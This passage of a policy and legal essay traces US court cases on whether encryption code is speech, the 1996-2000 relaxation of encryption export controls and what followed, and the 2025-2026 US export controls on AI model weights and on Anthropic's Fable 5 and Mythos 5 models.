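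Karn sued in 1995, arguing that it was irrational to treat the same text differently on paper and on a disk, and that the rule violated his freedom of speech. Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case in March 1996. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department put on the munitions list.

On the free-speech claim, Richey assumed that the code was speech and still ruled for the government. He found that officials restricted the disk because it could encrypt messages, not because of the ideas it expressed. That made the rule content-neutral, so he applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule is lawful if it serves an important government interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. He accepted that protecting intelligence gathering was an important interest, and he would not second-guess officials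 about how dangerous the disk was.

Karn appealed, but the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list before the appeals court could rule. In January 1997, the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. The case ended without a decision on them after the government relaxed the controls in 2000.

### Bernstein: a victory the court withdrew

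Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley. It made a cipher out of a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a message so that people can detect tampering. Officials controlled hash functions much less strictly than ciphers, so Snuffle showed how easily someone could turn a permitted tool into a restricted one.

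Bernstein wanted to publish the source code and a paper explaining the method. The State Department refused permission for both (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). With help from EFF, Bernstein sued in 1995, claiming that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on scientific speech.

The district court ruled for Bernstein and compared source code to mathematical and musical notation. It also suggested that compiled object code was a language that deserved protection. In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, also ruled for him, two to one, but on narrower grounds.

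According to Judge Krause (2026) in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Ninth Circuit majority treated encryption source code as expressive when people in the field used it that way. The majority noted that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and it had evidence that cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and let colleagues check their work. It held the licensing rules unlawful because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. It took no position on object code because it had no evidence that people used it to express anything.

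The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, called encryption source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. Academics could share it to show what they had built, but he did not think that made it speech.

Later in 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein describes the outcome as a settlement that let Bernstein post his work, while Krause writes that the rehearing was withdrawn as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. Bernstein then challenged the relaxed rules, but in October 2003 a judge dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a concrete threat against him.

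### Junger: protection without a final answer

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997, the Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter from his textbook that contained encryption code, but would need a license to export an electronic copy. Junger sued, and in 1998 a district judge ruled for the government, treating the code as a functional device.

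The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling in April 2000. It held that all source code is protected because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. This holding went further than the Ninth Circuit's opinion, because Junger did not have to prove that anyone used his particular programs to express ideas.

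The judges held that what encryption code does matters at a later stage, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The test they chose for that stage was intermediate scrutiny, which the government had passed in Karn's case. But the export rules had changed three months earlier, so the judges sent the case back to the district court without applying the test. That left no appeals court ruling in force on whether the encryption controls were constitutional, because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its own.

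A programmer might gain little by convincing a court that code is speech. In 2001, the Second Circuit, based in New York, upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that source code and object code are speech when one programmer uses them to communicate with another. But the law targeted the program's ability to decrypt DVDs, which the court held was not speech.

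EFF says the encryption litigation helped establish that "code is speech." Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Bernstein's case shows only that a text can be speech even though it is code. He is right about the case's legal weight, because the Ninth Circuit's opinion binds no one, not even in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. The Sixth Circuit's ruling binds courts in only four states, and it concerns source code.

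### The dispute over gun-printing files

A Texas company, Defense Distributed, later revived the argument. In 2013 it published files online for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department warned the company that it might have released controlled munitions data, and the company took the files down. In 2015 it sued the department, together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group.

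Like Judge Richey in Karn's case, a federal judge in Texas treated the files as speech but sided with the government. He found that the export rules were aimed at the files' effects on national security and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage. He refused to suspend the rules. An appeals court left his decision in place, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

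*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the company settled with the federal government in 2018, but New Jersey's attorney general then ordered it to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. That November, the state made it a crime to give anyone there, except licensed gun manufacturers, digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm or its parts. The company and the foundation sued again, and courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years over which should hear the case.

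On February 12, 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously ruled against the company. Krause wrote for the court that computer code can be speech, but that judges cannot assume it is, because all code has a function. Anyone who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider:

- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
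- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, including whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- what purpose the code serves
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, and a score cannot carry out a purely practical task just by being written. She also borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one. The robbery communicates something, but nobody has a free-speech right to commit it.

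The ruling did not decide whether gun-printing files are speech. The company's complaint combined printable designs with plain text files about firearms law, which the New Jersey statute does not restrict. The complaint also did not explain what the technical files communicated or how people used them. The district court had offered the company a chance to add this information, but the company declined.

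Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit's ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. The ruling did confirm that code can qualify, which the Third Circuit had never decided. But its test is harder to meet than the Sixth Circuit's, which does not require a company to prove expressive use.

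### Will the Supreme Court settle the question?

On August 10, 2026, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in their case against Jennifer Davenport, New Jersey's attorney general (No. 26-184). The petition concerns whether the New Jersey court should have returned the case to Texas and when the First Amendment covers computer code.

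The second question depends on when a court should consider what the code does. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue on the company's behalf that judges should first accept code as speech if it communicates anything, and then ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. They point out that courts treat threats and incitement this way, since judges still ask under what conditions the government may punish such speech, even though it can cause real harm. Under the Third Circuit's approach, by contrast, a programmer can lose before the government has to justify its rule.

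The order determines which side has to explain itself first. Blackman and Flores say the new test could force programmers to explain their work in expert-level technical detail at the start of a lawsuit. The concern is reasonable for unfamiliar kinds of file, although the company could have said much more about its own files than it did. But without some threshold, a person who distributed ransomware could make the government justify its rules under the First Amendment.

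The lower courts disagree, since Krause openly rejected the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. Blackman and Flores also claim support from the Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit, but nobody in the D.C. case had disputed that code was speech. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, a federal judge in Florida adopted its test in another case and refused temporary relief because the complaint did not contain enough facts.

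The Supreme Court's public docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition. The Court asked for a response on September 24, and Davenport filed a brief opposing review on November 25. As of December 2, the Court had not decided whether to take the case. Its request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court turns down many petitions after asking for a response. The complaint also contains few facts about the code, so the justices may wait for a case with more.

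### Would publishing an AI model count as speech?

The First Amendment would probably apply differently to an AI system's training code, weights and answers, because people use them in different ways.

| Activity | Does the First Amendment probably apply? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research papers and training code | Yes | Commercial code may get less protection than academic work |
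| Publishing model weights | Usually not | Some researchers share weights in order to study them |
| Selling hosted access | Yes, at least through the users' rights | Courts may see the restriction as regulating a service |
| Reading a model's answers | Yes | The law is unclear on how far a model's output reflects a person's intentions |

Mark and Scher want the government to restrict dangerous AI, and they wrote their paper to help lawmakers design rules that will survive in court. Still, they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model. Engineers write, discuss and refine these algorithms in languages such as Python, much as cryptographers do with source code. Secrecy rules for AI research would also ban publication, so the government would need evidence of damage far stronger than a general concern about future risks.

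Rozenshtein argues that the courts protected encryption source code because people used it to explain ideas to one another. A large model's weights, by contrast, are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot understand by looking at them, and people mostly distribute them so that computers can run the model. Rozenshtein therefore considers weights much closer to machine instructions than to a scientific paper.

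One reply is that weights are scientific data, which can be just as hard to read. Seismograph output means little to most people, but a researcher may have a right to publish it. Rozenshtein answers that people use seismograph data to learn about earthquakes, while they mainly use weights to make a computer do something. He also quotes Kerr's example of a new padlock, which is not speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

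Mark and Scher agree that weights probably fall outside the First Amendment, and they compare weights to object code. They are wrong that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in Bernstein's case, because the judges expressed no opinion on it. The Second Circuit accepted object code as speech between programmers. The comparison therefore helps the government less than they suggest, but their point that people do not use weights to talk to each other is still correct.

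Under the Third Circuit's test, a company that posts weights so that customers can run its chatbot would struggle to show that the numbers express an idea. A researcher who posts two versions of a small model so that colleagues can study how training changed it has a better claim. But a court could accept that claim and still uphold a restriction on posting the weights under intermediate scrutiny, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program.

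Rozenshtein allows for two other exceptions. Someone might distribute weights to protest AI regulation, and the act itself would then carry a message. A ban on weights might also stop people from using a model to read or create things. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself protected.

In 2024, Rozenshtein thought users would rarely need this second exception because most reached models through the cloud. The June 2026 order weakened that argument, because users can't reach a model if the government restricts both its weights and hosted access, though they can still use competing models.

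### Hosted access and the June 2026 order

A customer who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights, so it matters much less whether weights are speech. Whether this service counts as an export is disputed. Even if it does, a court would have to decide whether cutting it off restricts anyone's freedom of speech.

EFF argued in a June 2026 statement that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption, because people need software tools to express themselves. The comparison is only partly convincing. Bernstein wanted to publish his own work, whereas most of Anthropic's customers wanted to use a company's service. Those customers would have to rely on a right to use the model and read its answers, and none of the encryption cases decided whether such a right exists.

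If the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher would treat requiring a company to get government approval before it offers access as a licensing scheme. They think such a scheme could be lawful if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court. The June order looks weak by that measure because the Commerce Department imposed it through a letter to a single company. EFF mistakenly calls it an executive order, but its main complaint still applies. EFF considers export controls especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards, and it objects that other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing.

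The order's legal strength would also depend on whose access it blocked. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Foreigners living in the United States do, and the June order covered them too. Americans have a right to receive information, which the Court recognized in 1965 when it struck down restrictions on mail containing foreign political propaganda. Americans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, but the government could reply that its order applied only to foreign nationals.

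In national security cases, judges often accept predictions of harm that they would reject elsewhere. Mark and Scher rely on a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. That precedent would help defend a rule against serving particular dangerous customers. It offers less support for barring every foreign national, or for restricting weights published for anyone to download, because the case concerned help given directly to groups the government had named.

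EFF also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its public statements, even if the company's AI models are not speech. Anthropic had publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans, and the Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk." A court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's sanctions. To win the same argument against the export order, Anthropic would have to show that officials issued it in retaliation. EFF leaves open the possibility that the order was a misguided security measure, and it accepts that the risks of AI-assisted hacking may eventually justify limited rules.

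### Are a model's answers speech?

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a language model, much as they protect text produced with other tools. They doubt that courts will treat the model as a speaker with its own rights. The Supreme Court has protected corporate speech, but it reasoned that corporations are associations of people.

The comparison with other tools is not exact, because a painter controls each brush stroke, while someone who types a question into a chatbot may have no idea what the answer will be. Mark and Scher reply that a tool's unpredictability does not cancel the user's intention to communicate. Their argument works well for a person who asks a model to draft a speech. For someone who only wants information, a better argument is the reader's right to receive it, which courts have protected even when the speaker was a foreign propagandist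 with no rights in the United States.

If a model's answers are protected speech, rules about what it may tell people will be harder to defend than rules about who may download its weights. A ban on instructions for making biological weapons, for example, restricts text because of its subject, so courts would apply strict scrutiny. The government would need a compelling reason and could restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think such a ban could meet that test if it covered only narrowly defined dangers. The export rules on technical data, which may already apply to a model's answers, are much broader.

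An AI agent may send commands straight to other software without a human reading them. In the DVD case, the Second Circuit held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. By that reasoning, a model's explanation of a security flaw could be speech when a programmer reads it, but the commands it sends to exploit the flaw would not be. A license requirement for the whole model would restrict both.

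## Why were the controls relaxed, and what followed?

The Clinton administration relaxed US limits on encryption exports in steps between 1996 and 2000, under pressure from business, allied governments and the courts, though no final court ruling forced it to. The Defense Department helped write the terms. Police and intelligence agencies then looked for other ways to get information. Meanwhile, internet companies collected large amounts of data that they could read and hand over to the authorities.

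### What did the 1996 report recommend?

The National Research Council's panel included many former officials, and its chairman, Kenneth Dam, had held a senior post in Reagan's State Department. Diffie and Landau recall that many opponents of the government's policy therefore expected the panel to endorse it. After 18 months, the panel instead recommended relaxing the controls.

The National Research Council began its argument by forecasting that encryption would eventually spread everywhere, because people in every country would need to protect their information and the knowledge crossed borders easily. Export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain the knowledge. The council thought the government could still influence how fast encryption spread, and should use the time to prepare.

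The National Research Council made six main recommendations:

- No law should ban the manufacture, sale or use of any kind of encryption inside the United States.
- Congress and the administration should make encryption policy through open public debate.
- The policy should follow users' needs and the market more closely.
- The government should progressively relax export controls but not abolish them.
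- It should help police and intelligence agencies adapt, above all by developing new technical capabilities.
- It should promote information security in private companies, a task that no agency had.

The panel wanted companies to be able to export products with 56-bit DES as easily as they could already export 40-bit ones. In return, the companies would give the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary. Approved foreign companies could buy stronger products if they agreed to provide decrypted data in response to a lawful request. Embargoes on hostile states would remain, and the government would periodically raise the 56-bit threshold.

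The panel also argued that looser controls could help intelligence gathering. If foreign customers switched to foreign suppliers, American officials would know less about the encryption those customers used, and it might be stronger than DES. Foreign governments might also persuade their companies to sell weak products to Americans. The panel preferred that foreign customers buy American products with 56-bit keys.

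That compromise did not last, because EFF's machine broke a 56-bit key in 1998. The panel's advice to the agencies held up better. The panel predicted that new technical capabilities would help them more than promoting key escrow to customers who did not want it.

### The move to the Commerce Department

President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on November 15, 1996, moving most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list. In a memorandum that day, the White House (1996) gave two reasons for the move: people increasingly used encryption to protect private data, and the encryption market was important to the American economy. It also repeated that encryption could endanger national security if foreigners used it.

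At first, the transfer to Commerce changed the paperwork more than the policy. The Bureau of Export Administration wrote that it maintained "a continuity of controls," and the State Department staff who had handled encryption moved to Commerce too. The Justice Department gained a role in reviewing license applications. Commerce usually exempted software that anyone could obtain, but not encryption software. It also reserved the option to restrict printed code that a scanner could read.

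In September 1998, the administration let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. Diffie and Landau call this "too little, too late." Customers around the world had come to expect 128-bit keys, and a stronger cipher seemed to cost no more to build or run. Few customers saw a reason to accept a shorter key, though officials could argue that a very long one was pointless if the rest of the computer was insecure.

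### Why did allied support weaken?

American controls depended on other countries having similar ones. In December 1998, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to lift controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits, and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Products with longer keys stayed on the control list.

The American and German governments described the agreement differently. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Applauds Agreement on Encryption in International Export Control* (1998) presented it as an improvement in the controls, and the American envoy, David Aaron, said it would help level the playing field for exporters. The German Government (1998) announced that the members had relaxed the controls and that key recovery would not be required. Both descriptions were partly right, because the agreement freed weaker products but also gave Washington a common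 rule for stronger ones, which Diffie and Landau consider a coup. The agreement's weakness was that each country applied the rule at its own discretion, and some had never restricted encryption exports before.

France had been the main European supporter of key escrow. Its 1996 law let people use 40-bit encryption freely but required them to deposit the keys to anything stronger with an approved third party. On January 19, 1999, the government raised the limit to 128 bits and announced that it would remove restrictions on use altogether. *French Government Keen to Promote the Development of Internet in France* (Blocman, 1999) reports that the government wanted to remove obstacles to electronic trade and feared that France would be isolated from its main partners. In a statement reposted in *France Allows 128 Bit Crypto* (Young, 1999), the prime minister also called encryption an essential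 defense against electronic espionage.

France kept some controls. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said that it would continue to restrict exports above 56 bits and would make depositing keys optional. The prime minister also planned to require people to give decrypted text to the courts and to give the state better technical means. A British minister told the House of Lords (1999) that France was moving closer to the United Kingdom, which did not control the use of encryption.

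European suspicion of the United States grew after an April 1999 report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a surveillance network through which the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that the network was being used to steal business secrets. The US government said it did not pass secret intelligence to American companies. But according to Diffie and Landau, the affair united countries with very different encryption policies around the need to protect themselves from American eavesdropping.

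### Congress and the September 1999 announcement

Members of Congress had been proposing bills to loosen the controls since 1996. The best known was the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), three House committees backed looser controls, while the Armed Services and Intelligence committees approved much more restrictive versions. The Armed Services Committee deleted the bill's entire text and substituted the Protection of National Security and Public Safety Act (*House Report 106-117*). Diffie and Landau write only that the SAFE Act passed all five House committees with jurisdiction in 1999 and was on its way to a full vote, which makes its support sound broader than it was.

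On September 16, 1999, before the House could vote, the administration announced that companies would soon be able to export encryption with keys of any length to most customers. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) set out three conditions: the government would review products before sale, receive reports after export, and be able to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and countries of concern.

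Officials disagreed about how to describe the change, as the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) records. Attorney General Janet Reno said in her prepared remarks that it "substantially relaxes export controls." When a reporter later asked whether it was a relaxation, she said no. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, also rejected the word. He said his department had written the first draft of the strategy, and he complained that the old rules varied so much by country, industry and key length that they led to mistakes and security risks.

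Reno admitted that more criminals and terrorists would use encryption as a result. The administration therefore sent Congress a bill to fund an FBI technical center that would help police get evidence despite encryption. The bill would also have kept police methods secret in court so that police could reuse them. An early draft would have allowed secret searches for keys, but the administration removed that provision. Congress never enacted the bill.

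### What did the January 2000 rules free?

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* took effect on January 14, 2000. The new rules replaced most limits based on key length with distinctions between customers and types of product.

| Export | Rule from January 2000 |
|---|---|
| Products for private individuals and companies | Any key length, after one government review |
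| Retail products | Any key length, and foreign governments could buy them too |
| Other products for foreign governments | License required |
| Encryption services from telephone and internet companies | Allowed for the general public; license required for services specific to governments |
| Free, publicly available source code | No review, but the publisher had to notify the government |
| Products for an American company's foreign subsidiaries | No review |
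| Exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Existing restrictions remained |

A company could ship a product to private customers 30 days after submitting a complete request for review, unless officials told it to wait. Previously, exporters had to wait for an answer. Officials could still take longer if they decided that the review was not going properly, a condition Diffie and Landau thought was vague enough to allow unequal treatment.

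Companies also had to report some sales after the fact. When a reporter asked why the government cared where a product went after it left the country, Hamre replied that the agencies needed to understand what people were using so they could develop tools to deal with it.

Programmers who published source code for free could simply e-mail the government a copy or the web address. Posting code where anyone could download it no longer counted as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. The rules also let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review, which reduced the burden of the deemed export rule.

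"Retail" covered widely sold products that needed little customization or support, but excluded those designed to protect communications infrastructure. Diffie and Landau point out that national communication systems were the main target of American eavesdropping. They object that the exclusion could make it harder for friendly countries to protect such systems from terrorists.

In June 2000, the European Union ended encryption export controls among its members and with close trading partners. The United States followed on July 17 by dropping the 30-day wait for EU members and several other countries, and by treating their governments like private customers.

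### Which explanation fits best?

Diffie and Landau name the internet as the most obvious cause. Companies that wanted to trade online needed encryption that customers would trust, and the internet also made it harder to stop software at the border. The rules of January 2000 contain direct evidence that competition also mattered. Companies had told the Bureau of Export Administration that the EU might free its own trade in encryption, and the bureau promised not to leave American exporters at a disadvantage. It kept that promise within weeks of the EU's decision.

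The successful attacks on short keys weakened the case for 40-bit and 56-bit limits, but they do not explain why the government dropped key-length limits for most customers. It could have raised the limit to 64 or 80 bits, as it had earlier raised it from 40 to 56.

Fear of losing in court better explains why the government freed source code. Diffie and Landau say officials worried about a Supreme Court defeat after the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. But that ruling did not cover compiled programs, which made up most of the commercial market, so fear of losing in court does not explain why the government freed those too.

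The source code provision also responded to a practical problem with licensing, which depends on an identifiable company making a finished product and controlling its sale. Volunteers in many countries were now writing open-source software together, and if an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreigners could add it. The Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged that it had written the provision partly with open-source software in mind.

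Congress added pressure but probably could not have changed the rules by itself. The president had threatened to veto the SAFE Act, and its supporters did not have the votes to override him. Diffie and Landau think the administration acted first to avoid losing control to Congress. Changing a regulation instead of accepting a law let it keep the power to tighten the rules again. CIOL, a technology news site, reported that industry lobbying was hurting the Democrats' prospects in 2000. Vice President Gore, who was running for president, needed support in Silicon Valley. An electoral motive fits the timing but is hard to prove.

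The Defense Department had its own reasons for relaxing the controls. It wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies had little incentive to include strong encryption in products they could not export. Hamre also said that his department was the largest organization online and as vulnerable as any other. His denial that industry had forced the change was self-serving, because nobody in his position would have wanted to admit defeat. But the relaxed rules kept the two things he had called essential, a technical review before export and reports afterwards. They also kept licenses for many sales to foreign governments, which Hamre told a reporter was "because we insisted on it."

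Commercial demand therefore best explains why the controls were relaxed, since it grew throughout the period and affected almost every part of the rules. The courts and Congress help explain why the administration acted in September 1999. The security agencies' influence is clearest in the controls the administration refused to give up.

### Did the feared harm come?

The September 11 attacks were the first major test of the relaxed controls. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. Within weeks, Senator Judd Gregg proposed new encryption controls, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea. Investigators often learned more from who was calling whom, and from where, than from what people said. Al-Qaeda members used cellphones that they believed were anonymous,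 and tracking these phones led to several arrests.

American wiretap statistics support the same conclusion for ordinary crime. The federal courts' annual wiretap reports record when police encounter encryption. In 2012, officials reported for the first time that it had stopped them from reading intercepted messages, in four wiretaps. In 2013, judges approved about 3,600 federal and state wiretaps. State investigators encountered encryption in 41 wiretaps that year and could not read the messages in nine. In 1998, the number of criminal cases involving encryption was supposedly growing by at least 50 percent a year, a rate that would have multiplied the cases more than 400 times by 2013.

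The two sets of figures measure different things. Wiretap reports leave out seized phones and computers, and they cannot count investigators who never asked for a wiretap because they expected encryption to defeat it. The reports also cover only the police, not foreign intelligence.

The export rules changed in 2000, but most messages and phones still had no strong encryption by default, and companies began to change this on a large scale only after 2013. The low numbers from earlier years therefore show that allowing strong encryption did little immediate harm to the police, but not what happens once almost everyone uses it.

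Police concern returned in September 2014, when Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. Officials called the problem "going dark," meaning that they would lose access to evidence that a court had allowed them to collect. FBI director James Comey said the change would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law." Kehl and colleagues report that he asked Congress to make companies provide a way in, and that intelligence officials supported him. In 2016, the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked people in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case after an outside party found another way into the phone. The encryption had delayed the FBI, but the FBI did not need a new law to overcome it.

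### What did the 2013 disclosures show?

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists secret documents showing that the NSA had been working to defeat commercial encryption by other means. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, dates the NSA's BULLRUN program to 2000, the year the export rules changed. Drawing on research by the sociologist Karina Rider, she says the NSA used it to obtain data through technology companies, and to undermine encryption where it could not get their help. Britain had a similar program called EDGEHILL.

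One allegation was that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to weaken encryption software that RSA sold to other companies. Encryption programs need unpredictable numbers to create keys. RSA's software used a random-number generator that had become part of a federal standard in 2006. In 2007, cryptographers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could also hold a secret that let them predict its output and work out keys without trying them all. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product.

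The disclosures are mixed evidence about the harm the NSA had feared. The agency evidently considered encryption a serious enough obstacle to justify a large effort against it. But the effort also shows that the agency could still collect information after most of the export controls ended. Outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence it lost overall.

The secret methods had a drawback that the export rules did not. A customer could find out that an export-grade browser used 40-bit keys and buy an add-on that strengthened it. But customers do not know they need protection from a weakness hidden in a standard, and another government or a criminal might find it.

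### Who gained power?

The National Research Council's panel had described encryption as a challenge to "the balance of power between the government and the individual." Individuals did gain from strong encryption, which Kehl and colleagues credit with making online banking, electronic medical records and secure remote work possible, and with protecting free expression. It also made messages harder for governments and thieves to read as they crossed the network.

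Companies gained as well, because encrypting a connection does not hide information from the company at the other end. When someone sends a message through an ordinary encrypted website, an eavesdropper sees only scrambled data, but the company's server decrypts it. The company can then study the message, use it to choose advertisements or give it to the police. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender and the recipient have the keys.

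Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argued in a keynote speech to a security conference in February 2024 that the legacy of the 1990s was "to trade privacy for encryption." In 1997, the Clinton administration published a plan for internet commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on how companies could monitor their users. Two years later, it announced the end of most encryption controls. Companies quickly encrypted payments, which they needed to protect, but large e-mail providers did not make programs like PGP part of their standard service.

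Whittaker thinks this arrangement also suited the government, because it could stop demanding a way into everyone's encryption and quietly ask companies for data, including some it could not legally have collected itself. She suspects that officials understood this when they relaxed the controls, but says she has no hard proof. The 1999 briefing offers limited support. Reno said the police would work with industry under their existing powers, but she was talking about technical help and did not mention the data companies gathered for advertising.

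As an example of the consequences, Whittaker cites Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska woman who helped her daughter obtain an abortion in 2022. Meta gave the police the pair's Facebook messages, which it could read, and Burgess was sentenced to two years in prison.

Whittaker extends the argument to AI. In the early 2010s, researchers found that older AI methods worked far better with large amounts of data and computing power. Google, Meta and similar companies already had both from their advertising businesses, so she sees AI as a way of extending their power. Her account fits the companies she names better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which became leading AI developers without starting as advertising businesses.

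She warns privacy advocates not to repeat their strategy of the 1990s, when, in her view, they treated the government as the only threat and trusted the market to protect people. She wants them to defend end-to-end encryption while challenging companies' business models and control over who gets privacy. She also opposes laws that claim to hold large companies accountable by making them monitor their users more closely.

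But relaxing the controls arguably did not cause most of the data collection she describes. Americans could already use strong encryption, and by 1999 online merchants could offer it to foreign customers. Online shopping and advertising could probably have grown under the old rules, though less securely and at greater cost. Limiting what companies could collect would have required a privacy law, whether or not the export controls stayed in place.

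Whittaker accepts part of this, calling the relaxation an important win and saying that a government-approved system with a back door would have been worse. She also credits the reaction to Snowden's disclosures with spreading encryption on the web and on phones, which would have been harder for companies under the old rules. Her stronger point is that the freedom to use encryption left companies to decide whether their customers would get it. American law allowed Meta to protect the Burgess family's messages with end-to-end encryption, but Meta had not done so.

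## What happened when the US put export controls on AI models?

The US government has put export controls on AI models twice. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a general rule restricting exports of the most powerful models' weights, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed controls on two models in a letter to one company, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks. The department withdrew the order before any court ruled on it, so it is still unclear whether US law lets officials control who may use a model over the internet.

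### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. According to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, companies would need licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That much training would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Like key length in the 1990s, the threshold gave officials a single number to check, but it measured the computation used to train a model rather than what the model could do.

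The rule required exporters to get a license for every destination, but exceptions made it milder than it looked. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes one that let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send closed weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. They had to meet strict security conditions if they stored the weights abroad. According to National Law Review, these companies also needed no license to let their permanent foreign employees work with the weights.

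Published weights were exempt, because export law does not cover published software or technology. If a company trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private, the rule could still apply to the new model. Closed models above the threshold were also exempt if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The exemption for closed models kept the government from restricting abilities that anyone could already download, but each strong open-weight release would also shrink the rule's scope.

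Foreign customers would hardly have noticed the rule, because it did not restrict hosted access.

Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, as Pillsbury recounts, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it. But the press release did not repeal the rule. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that would have removed parts of the old one, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In late June, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described the license requirement for weights as one BIS was still not enforcing.

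### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to voluntarily show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release. Anthropic was already working with officials on Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

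Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A good enough way around Fable 5's filters could therefore have given the public abilities that the company had reserved for vetted partners.

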